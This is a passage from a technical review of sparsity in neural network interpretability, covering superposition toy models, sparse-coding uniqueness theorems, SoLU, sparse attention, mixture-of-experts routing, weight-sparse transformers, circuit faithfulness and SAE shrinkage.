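A model with 20 features and five dimensions followed the same pattern as the network with five features and two dimensions. Each feature was 70% as important as the one before. As features became rarer, the model packed in more of them, starting with the less important ones and leaving the most important ones untouched at first. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, no matter how rare features were.

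The smallest case, two features and one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Let each feature be equally important and present with probability $p = 1 - S$. The model can keep one feature and output the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error equal to the missing feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it can store the two as opposites, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the negative value in the other's output, and both outputs are correct. Errors occur only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error over all inputs is $p^2/3$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. If both features are always present, the error is 0.333 with sharing and 0.083 with one feature dropped. At $p = 0.1$, these fall to 0.003 and 0.031.

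Elhage and colleagues also trained models on this problem while varying how rare and how important the features were. The result switched abruptly between dropping a feature, making it share a dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own.

In the toy models, the experimenters made the features sparse and chose a loss that rewards the model for reconstructing every one of them. The results show that a network will pack rare features into few dimensions if the data contains such features and the task requires them. They don't show whether language models meet those conditions, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

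### Concentration that language models learn

Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, made an early attempt to find learned sparsity in a language model. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and scored its vectors by $L_2/L_1$, the inverse of the ratio in Hoyer's measure, so a higher score means more concentration. More common input words produced more concentrated activations. The gradients reaching the top layer were also more concentrated when the word to be predicted was common, meaning that training was adjusting a few units in particular. The correlation between the predicted word's frequency and gradient concentration grew stronger over training.

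The paper's title uses "naturally" loosely, to mean that nobody enforced the sparsity. The link with word frequency ties the sparsity to the data, but common words also receive more updates, so the pattern could reflect exposure alone. Even after controlling for frequency, Saphra and Lopez found that gradients were more concentrated for function words such as "the" than for content words, which is better evidence of learned structure.

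More recent work has looked at attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention takes a weighted average over the available tokens, and it is sparse when nearly all the weight falls on a few of them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) begins with a task in which the model sees $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers each and the answer depends only on the last one, through a fixed matrix. The model has to learn both the matrix and which token to attend to. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets only $1/T$ of the weight and the matrix improves slowly. Once the matrix is partly right, attending to the right token starts to reduce the error, and better attention speeds up the learning of the matrix. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.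 The length of the flat period grows roughly as $T\sqrt{d}$, and repeating the relevant token $B$ times divides it by about $B$.

Unlike that task, the team's other task does not require sparse attention by design. The model reads a list of paired tokens followed by the first member of one pair, and must output that token's partner. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, a circuit in which one attention layer links each token to its predecessor and another finds the matching pair. The ability again appeared suddenly, and it took longer with more pairs or a larger vocabulary. It appeared up to four times sooner when the queried token was repeated within a sequence, and up to twice as soon when certain tokens were over-represented across the training set. With too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent partner, that failed on ordinary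 sequences.

In these experiments the sparsity clearly depends on the data. Attention narrows because the answer is in one place in the text, and the make-up of the training set determines when it narrows. But this is sparsity over positions, and it does not show that the vector at any one position is a sum of a few features.

### When only one sparse code is possible

Even if a network's activations really are sums of a few feature directions, different sets of features can produce the same vector. This happens in the toy models' pentagon, where each direction has a neighbour 72° away on either side. Adding those two neighbours at equal strength gives a weaker copy of the direction between them, so a vector pointing that way could come from one feature or two.

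The risk depends on how much the directions overlap. The usual measure is mutual coherence, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, defines as the largest absolute cosine between any two directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|\langle a_i, a_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|}.$$

If $x$ is a sum of $k$ directions, its sparse code is unique when

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

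*Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper about locating signal sources, gives this as a standard condition for exact recovery. The proof of uniqueness is short. Give every direction length 1, and suppose that two different codes, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, produce the same $x$. Their difference $z$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $\sum_j z_j a_j = 0$. Let $z_i$ be the largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with $a_i$ gives

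$$|z_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \ne i} |z_j| \le \mu\,(2k-1)\,|z_i| ,$$

so $\mu(2k-1)$ must be at least 1. If $k$ is below the bound, that is impossible, and the two codes must be the same.

With $\mu = 0.1$ the bound is 5.5, so any combination of up to five features has a unique code. The pentagon has a coherence of about 0.81, which gives a bound of about 1.1. The bound therefore guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active, as the example of the two neighbours suggests.

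The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it has to cover even the most confusing combination of features, and a single closely aligned pair of directions raises $\mu$ for the whole dictionary. It also becomes strict when there are many directions. According to the Welch bound, which the survey also gives, $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions have a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. For 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, this minimum is about 0.044. The condition therefore cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 11 active features, however well the directions are spread.

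Typical combinations are easier to recover. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that if the directions are suitably spread, recovery succeeds with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(n/k)$. If that constant were 1, the same dictionary would allow about 67 active features. But the constant depends on the directions, and both results assume that the analyst already knows those directions.

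### When the dictionary is unknown too

An SAE has to learn the directions and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this problem can also have a unique solution. They assume that no two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries give the same vector, and that the data contains enough examples of every combination of $k$ directions. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with $k$ active directions has the same directions as the original, apart from their order and scale.

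One version of their proofs uses $k + 1$ random examples of each combination, which comes to about 450 million for 100 directions with five active. That many examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that about $n \log n$ random examples are enough when there are only as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the directions. Real activations are also noisy. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the uniqueness result to noisy data, proving that a unique and stable answer is typical.

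All of these results fix the number of active directions in advance. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) asked whether a dictionary with a different size or sparsity could describe the same activations equally well. They assume that a true dictionary exists, that at most $K$ of its features are active on any input, and that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ features in enough variety. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary needs at least $K$ active features on some inputs, and any exact dictionary with fewer directions needs at least $2K$. As an illustration, they describe a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space when both are present, but describing a tree on its own now takes two words, the invented one and another for "no pavement".

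They also prove that even a dictionary that is too small should find the most common true features, if its sparsity is set appropriately. This can be tested without knowing the true features, because features found by a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features from SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The overlap was mostly zero and never above 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

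These matches are good evidence that the SAEs respond to something stable in the vectors, although about 30% of the smaller SAEs' features did not persist. The matches do not show that the embedding model uses those features.

Even when a unique answer exists, an SAE may not find it. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when two or more features can be active at once in superposition, an encoder made of one matrix and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all the codes, even where compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. The encoder's pre-activations have no more independent dimensions than the activation vector, and applying a nonlinearity to each pre-activation separately cannot distinguish every combination of active features. In small simulations with known codes, encoders with an extra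 hidden layer recovered the codes more accurately.

Other guarantees for SAEs require strong conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method which adjusts the SAE's biases recovers every feature if the data follows a particular statistical model.

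### How a penalty can reveal structure it did not create

The uniqueness theorems explain how a sparsity penalty can recover structure that is already in the data. Many dictionaries can reconstruct a set of activations if there is no limit on how many directions they use at a time. But if each activation was built from only a few directions and the theorems' conditions hold, only one dictionary of that size can reconstruct them all exactly with so few. The penalty steers the search towards that dictionary, but the data determines which directions it contains. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not depend on the algorithm, so any method that reaches an exact sparse reconstruction has found the original directions.

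On data without such structure, the same penalty causes reconstruction error. With $k$ active directions, a dictionary can reconstruct exactly only the vectors in a finite collection of $k$-dimensional slices of the activation space. If $k$ is smaller than the number of dimensions, a vector drawn from a normal distribution almost surely lies outside all of them. Evidence for real structure therefore comes from comparing how well an SAE reconstructs the data with how well it reconstructs suitable unstructured data at the same sparsity and dictionary size. In practice, SAEs always leave some error on language model activations, so the exact theorems never strictly apply to them.

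Another difficulty is that an SAE trained on a network's activations could recover structure that was already in the input and that the network merely passed along. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of natural photographs to half their size with a random matrix and then applied sparse coding to the result. The learned directions looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar oriented edges appeared. Sparse coding had recovered real structure in the photographs, even though the random matrix had learned nothing.

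### A decoder-free autoencoder

If sparse features appeared with no sparsity penalty at all, it would be harder to blame them on the tool. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, reports such a case, using a single layer of 64 ReLU units trained on images of handwritten digits. The model has no decoder and no L1 penalty. With $d_j$ for the output of unit $j$, its loss is

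$$L = -\log \sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \|\mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is low when at least one output is small. The second rewards each unit for varying from image to image, and the third penalises correlations between units. On average 27% of the units were non-zero, compared with 50% in an SAE of the same width with an L1 penalty. A simple classifier using the units as input identified 93.4% of digits correctly, against 90.3% for the SAE. Oursland did not tune the SAE's penalty, so its 50% is not a strong baseline.

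The loss appears to force sparsity indirectly. The gradient of the first term with respect to $d_j$ is $e^{-d_j}/\sum_i e^{-d_i}$, which is always positive, so this term pushes every output towards zero, as an L1 penalty does. When Oursland trained with this term alone, all 64 units died. The variance term prevents this by favouring units whose outputs vary more. A unit with an average output of 1 has a variance of 1 if it outputs 2 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, and a variance of 9 if it outputs 10 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. Together, the two terms favour units that are usually off and occasionally have large outputs.

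Oursland instead credits the third term, arguing that uncorrelated units must specialise in different inputs. That may contribute, but it cannot fully explain the sparsity, because independent random numbers are uncorrelated and need not be sparse. The experiments that removed one term at a time measured dead units and redundancy but not the share of active units, so they do not show which term contributes most to sparsity.

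Zeros also have an unusual meaning here, because Oursland treats each output as a distance from a learned prototype, so zero means a strong match. On this reading, a typical image strongly matches the 73% of units that output zero and fits the non-zero 27% less well. The low number of non-zero units is therefore not a count of the concepts present in the image.

### Assumptions that could fail

The argument that natural sparsity can be recovered assumes that activations are sums of features. Klindt and colleagues note that a plain sum loses information about which features belong together. For example, "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" add up to the same vector whether the triangle or the square is blue. A network that can tell these two scenes apart must represent something more, perhaps features for particular combinations or a code that is not a sum.

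Recovery also assumes that each feature is rarely active, and a signal that is on for almost every input violates this assumption. Each such signal adds to $k$, the number of active directions, so theorems that depend on a small $k$ become less useful as these signals accumulate. The theorems also require $k$ to be roughly right, since an SAE with the wrong L0 can mix features together.

Features may also fail to vary independently. If two features are always active together at a fixed ratio, their directions appear only as one combined direction, and no method can separate them using the activations alone. A network may also merge features that are always on or off together but vary independently in strength. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on three pairs of such features. When the features were present less than about 5% of the time, the model stored all six. At 25% to 50%, it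 stored only one direction per pair, roughly the sum of the two features, and lost the difference between them. Partial dependence is less damaging. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that large enough dictionaries can recover both a general feature and the specific ones that imply it, such as a country and its cities. In their tests on geography, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes of SAE had the best recovery at every level. Some general features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

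The theorems also assume that each feature is a single direction with a strength. Klindt and colleagues give the pose of an object as a counterexample, because a full rotation returns the object to its starting orientation. Suppose a network represents the angle as a point on a circle in two dimensions. An SAE limited to one active latent at a time can approximate the circle by assigning each latent a short arc. Each latent would then be sparse and easy to describe, for example as "facing left", but the number of latents would depend on the size of the dictionary, and the boundaries between them would not correspond to anything in the network.

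## Sparsity built into a model before or during training

An SAE that covers a circle with short arcs produces sparse latents that the network does not use. Designers can avoid this problem by building sparsity into the model, so that it computes with the sparse parts. They still need to check whether the parts they can interpret account for the whole computation, and whether their findings apply to ordinary dense models.

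### Penalties and limits on activations

The simplest method adds an L1 penalty on the model's own activations to its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda$ for any positive activation, however small. By contrast, the downward push at the start of ordinary training fades as an activation approaches zero. Under the penalty, a neuron stays on only if lowering its activation would raise the task loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit. This penalty produced the very sparse layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter language model described earlier.

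A TopK rule instead caps the number of active neurons at $k$. Li and colleagues, who studied unforced sparsity in T5, also used this rule to build Top-k Transformers, which were nearly as accurate as ordinary transformers. With a small $k$, they were also less affected by mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs, and they were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched their accuracy. These tests didn't measure whether a person can understand what a neuron does.

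Neither method limits how many things a neuron responds to across different inputs. This explains how neurons could remain polysemantic even in Bricken and colleagues' models, where only one neuron was active at a time.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to give features their own neurons by changing the activation function. Softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to 1, with the largest entries getting most of the total. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax value:

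$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

Large entries therefore suppress small ones. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature represented by a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors lining features up with individual neurons.

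On its own, the SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. With a layer normalisation after the SoLU to subtract the vector's mean and rescale the result to a fixed size, the models matched ordinary ones at every size tested, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

To test readability, team members examined randomly chosen neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and judged whether a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed without SoLU and about 60% passed with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the team tested only 60 neurons from each version.

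The normalisation that restored performance also seems to have let features spread across neurons again. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the spread-out feature looks minor. After normalisation, however, the two vectors become (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same length. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron, so the rescaling cancels it:

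$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x}) .$$

The exponential still favours large entries, but dividing by the total changes only the pre-normalisation values that researchers inspect. The rest of the model receives the same vector with or without the division.

Elhage and colleagues looked for these hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples, without blinding, and found that weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the normalisation than before it. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and probably others harder to find. Anyone who looks only at the SoLU outputs could miss the harder-to-find features and believe they had understood everything.

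They later lost confidence in their readability test as well, because it relied on each neuron's strongest activations. A design that favours clear strong activations can score well on such a test even if the weaker ones remain mixed.

### Sparse attention

Attention also uses softmax to set its weights, so no token gets a weight of exactly zero. An alternative called sparsemax can give zero weights because it picks the vector closest to the raw scores from among those with non-negative entries that sum to 1. For scores of (1, 0.5, −1), softmax gives weights of about (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), while sparsemax gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). Some researchers hoped that the tokens with non-zero weights would be the ones behind the model's decision.

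Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on three text classification tasks, using recurrent networks and transformers, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. Attention weights usually apply to vectors computed by earlier layers, which may already mix information from many tokens. The team used gradients to measure how evenly the input tokens influenced each vector, on a scale from 0 (only one token matters) to 1 (all matter equally). For a transformer classifying film reviews, the average was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. So even when a weight of zero removes the vector at one position, the word at that position can still affect the decision through other vectors.

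In the film-review models, attention weights also agreed less with gradient measures of each token's importance as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the constraint by spreading information across vectors. They also write that importance spreads over more tokens as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they print are all negative, which would mean that it becomes more concentrated, so this result is hard to use. They mention a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful. Their experiments give good reason not to read sparse attention as a list of important words, but weaker evidence that sparsity makes explanations worse.

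More recent work uses sparse attention to simplify the paths information takes through a model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and makes its attention sparse while preserving its original loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes SPARTAN, a related system that learns to predict how objects in a scene behave. Its training penalises the number of attention links while keeping performance level with a dense version.

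If performance stays the same, many of the original links were unnecessary, and researchers have fewer paths to trace. They must still work out what the vectors passed along the remaining links contain. The post-training study also does not show whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would develop different circuits.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model applies a TopK rule to groups of neurons. It replaces an MLP block with $N$ separate networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer's output is

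$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and the weight $g_i$ is zero for all but the chosen experts. Developers use this design mainly because it allows a large model to run at the cost of a smaller one, but some researchers hoped that the experts would also be easier to understand.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this on twelve MoE and dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, they trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from only 1 to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron for that concept. In MoE experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, whereas dense models did much worse with one neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models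 that activated a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to score better.

Some of this advantage may come from the test. Herbst and colleagues used only the tokens that the router had sent to each expert, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They balanced examples with and without the concept before this filtering, but the filtered set may not be balanced. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. They also used the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives models with more experts more chances to score well. Models with sparser routing often have more experts, so this could also affect the trend with sparsity.

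They then treated whole experts as the units to interpret. One language model described hundreds of experts based on texts that produced large outputs from them, and another tested the descriptions on new texts. The experts appeared to do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. This may explain why earlier studies that looked for experts specializing in broad subjects had mixed results. *RouterInterp* (2026) notes, for example, that the developers of the MoE model Mixtral saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts chosen for it.

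Even if each expert has a clear function, the router's choices may be hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* argues that a router may send tokens to the same expert for several unrelated reasons. Explaining what the expert does would then not explain why the model used it.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives each expert a rank of 1, the minimum, so its output is always a multiple of a single vector. The paper calls these experts "monosemantic by construction", but a comparison of their output vectors with the model's vocabulary identified only 15% as specialists in a category such as time, geography or finance. An expert that writes in one direction can still respond to many different kinds of input, and that direction need not match a human concept.

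*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations instead of choosing experts only for performance. Ordinary MoE models were not built to be interpretable, so the results of Herbst and colleagues are more relevant to models already in use.

### Training with most weights at zero

All these methods leave most of a model's weights nonzero. A neuron that rarely fires may still have thousands of inputs, and may have too many connections to other neurons to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the connections themselves readable by training models in which most weights are zero.

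The OpenAI team trained small GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. Training began with dense matrices, and this fraction usually fell steadily over the first half of the run. The optimiser still updated every weight, including the zeros, so a removed connection could return if its weight grew large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

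Gao and colleagues also forced the models' activations to be sparse, usually by keeping only the largest quarter of them at the points where each model's parts read, compute and write values. They kept one part dense, a table giving the likely next token after each single token, so the sparse weights did not need to store common pairs.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that can do the task when all other nodes are switched off. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

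To find the circuit, they gave each node $i$ a trainable number $\tau_i$ and multiplied its activation by a step function of that number, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. They replaced the activation of each removed node with its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. They then trained the $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

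where $c$ sets the cost of each node. A step function has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. Finally, they adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit reached a set task loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% on the correct answer.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted its training text about equally well. The difference is partly due to the team measuring circuit size by counting edges, which are non-zero weights. A sparse model will tend to have fewer edges in a circuit even if the circuit needs just as many nodes.

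### Reading the circuits

The researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, spending about a day on each. One predicts whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The two neurons and the two main attention channels are connected to the whole model by only 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit, so their other connections are also few enough to check.

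Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a long list should cause errors by diluting the average. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model and found that it did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error on inputs they had not used to find it.

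The circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. Some nodes took part in several tasks, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes, though less than in dense models. Even in the string circuit, only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by using a language model to study individual weights over the full training distribution instead of on one task.

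Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed produced smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed for dense blocks of numbers. The team struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and it doubts that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

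Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream. The team measured this by kurtosis, because values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero. This sparsity is natural only in a loose sense, because although the team did not enforce it directly, the constraint on the weights limited how many parts of the model could write to each coordinate.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

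Gao and colleagues found that a circuit still performed its task when they mean-ablated everything outside it, replacing those activations with their averages. This shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the full model needs at least some of the circuit's nodes. But a circuit can pass both tests and still work differently from the full model, because its nodes may do something new once the others are ablated. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of averages.

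In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found cases of this problem. He first repeated the comparison of circuit sizes, counting nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. This suggests that the advantage does not come only from counting edges, though it varies by task.

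In sentences such as "when Rita went home, she", the model normally predicts "she" or "he" depending on the name. Drori then searched for a circuit that did a nonsense task instead, predicting "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The full model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search had built a new mechanism out of the model's parts.

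Nodes in circuits for real tasks could also play different roles than they did in the full model. In the full model, one attention head found the name by attending mostly to it. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and relied on other nodes that were active only on names. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements, but did not do so in the full model.

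These differences affected behaviour on new inputs. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about two people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct answer an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so the failing circuits were using a different rule.

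Normalisation was part of the cause, as it was with SoLU. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes can have a much greater effect than in the full model. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing it improved performance on the same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

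Drori set removed activations to zero instead of to their average, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful, so his results do not show how often the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. He stresses that the results are evidence against the method of finding circuits, not against weight-sparse training. A sparse model may well be easier to understand even if this method sometimes gives a wrong description of it.

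### Sparsity added to a trained model

Training a sparse model takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if pruning a dense one had the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on vision transformers by removing 70% or 90% of their weights and then training them briefly to recover accuracy. For each of 100 types of object, he searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced the model's own decisions about that type. He compared circuits that matched their models equally closely, and prevented normalisation from enlarging the remaining activations.

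The pruned models' circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But the share of nodes in the circuits rose slightly, from 15.0% in the dense model to between 15.6% and 15.9%. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised.

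Zhang also trained a dense model further without pruning it, to separate the effects of pruning from those of the extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the ability of individual neurons to pick out an object type was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 after 70% pruning, and 0.773 in the unpruned control. The extra training could therefore account for the whole decline. It may also have caused similar changes that researchers attributed to pruning in earlier comparisons between pruned and original models.

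Zhang tested these circuits without ablating nodes. When Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the pruned weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 types, restoring the weights in a type's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

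Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, that extreme sparsity destroys interpretability. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to an image model and trained the two together while lowering the TopK limit on active latents from 500 to 50 per image. By the end, 34% of the latents never or almost never fired on one set of simple synthetic images, and 63% on another. With an L1 penalty instead of TopK, the figures were 42% and 91%.

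This is weak evidence for their conclusion. The images vary in only five or six ways, such as shape, size and colour, so a dictionary of 8,192 latents may be far larger than needed. A latent can go unused without the model losing a concept, and reconstruction error stayed stable throughout. The paper also reports inconsistent values for its main measure of interpretability, the number of latents that specialise in one property of the images. For the first set of images with 50 active latents, one table gives 1,188 specialised latents and another gives 328. Roy and colleagues show that many latents can die under strong sparsity, but not that interpretability has a fundamental limit.

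### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Weight-sparse models would be more useful if they could help explain the dense models that people actually use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, small networks that translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one. They placed a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Its encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ to the sparse model's activations $h_i^{s}$ with a matrix and a TopK rule, and its decoder $g_i$ maps them back with another matrix. The team trained the sparse model and the bridges together, and one part of the loss measures the translation error in both directions:

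$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}), h_i^{s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}), h_i^{d}\big),$$

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. Another part takes activations from one model, translates them at a single point and runs the remaining layers of the other. It penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model. Together, these terms encourage the sparse model to represent the same information as the dense one at each layer.

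The researchers tested the bridges by changing a node in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. One node distinguished single from double quotation marks. When they changed its value on a string that began with a double mark, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single mark. Changing a node that marked lines of code ending in a colon also made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

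These tests show that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model calculates its answer through the same steps as the sparse one. The team chose the nodes by hand and used models with only four layers, and it calls the results preliminary.

In an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a drawback of the method, but he accepts this because the circuits are so clean. Dense models may also be less tangled than this approach assumes, since Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons in an ordinary language model.

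Another approach is to rewrite a dense model's weights in a sparse form. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Zhang, 2026) does this for pretrained language models and reports smaller circuits that reproduce the models' behaviour equally well. This avoids having to train a sparse model, but the circuits consist of new units created by the decomposition. As with an SAE, researchers then have to show that the original model uses those units.

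## How sparsity penalties distort a decomposition

The way an SAE enforces sparsity affects how it decomposes a model's activations. Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations well but differ in which features they identify and how strong those features are.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength $x$ and a single latent $a$ has to report it. Training minimises

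$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda |a| .$$

For positive $a$ the derivative is $-2(x - a) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the best choice is zero, so for positive $x$

$$a = \max\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

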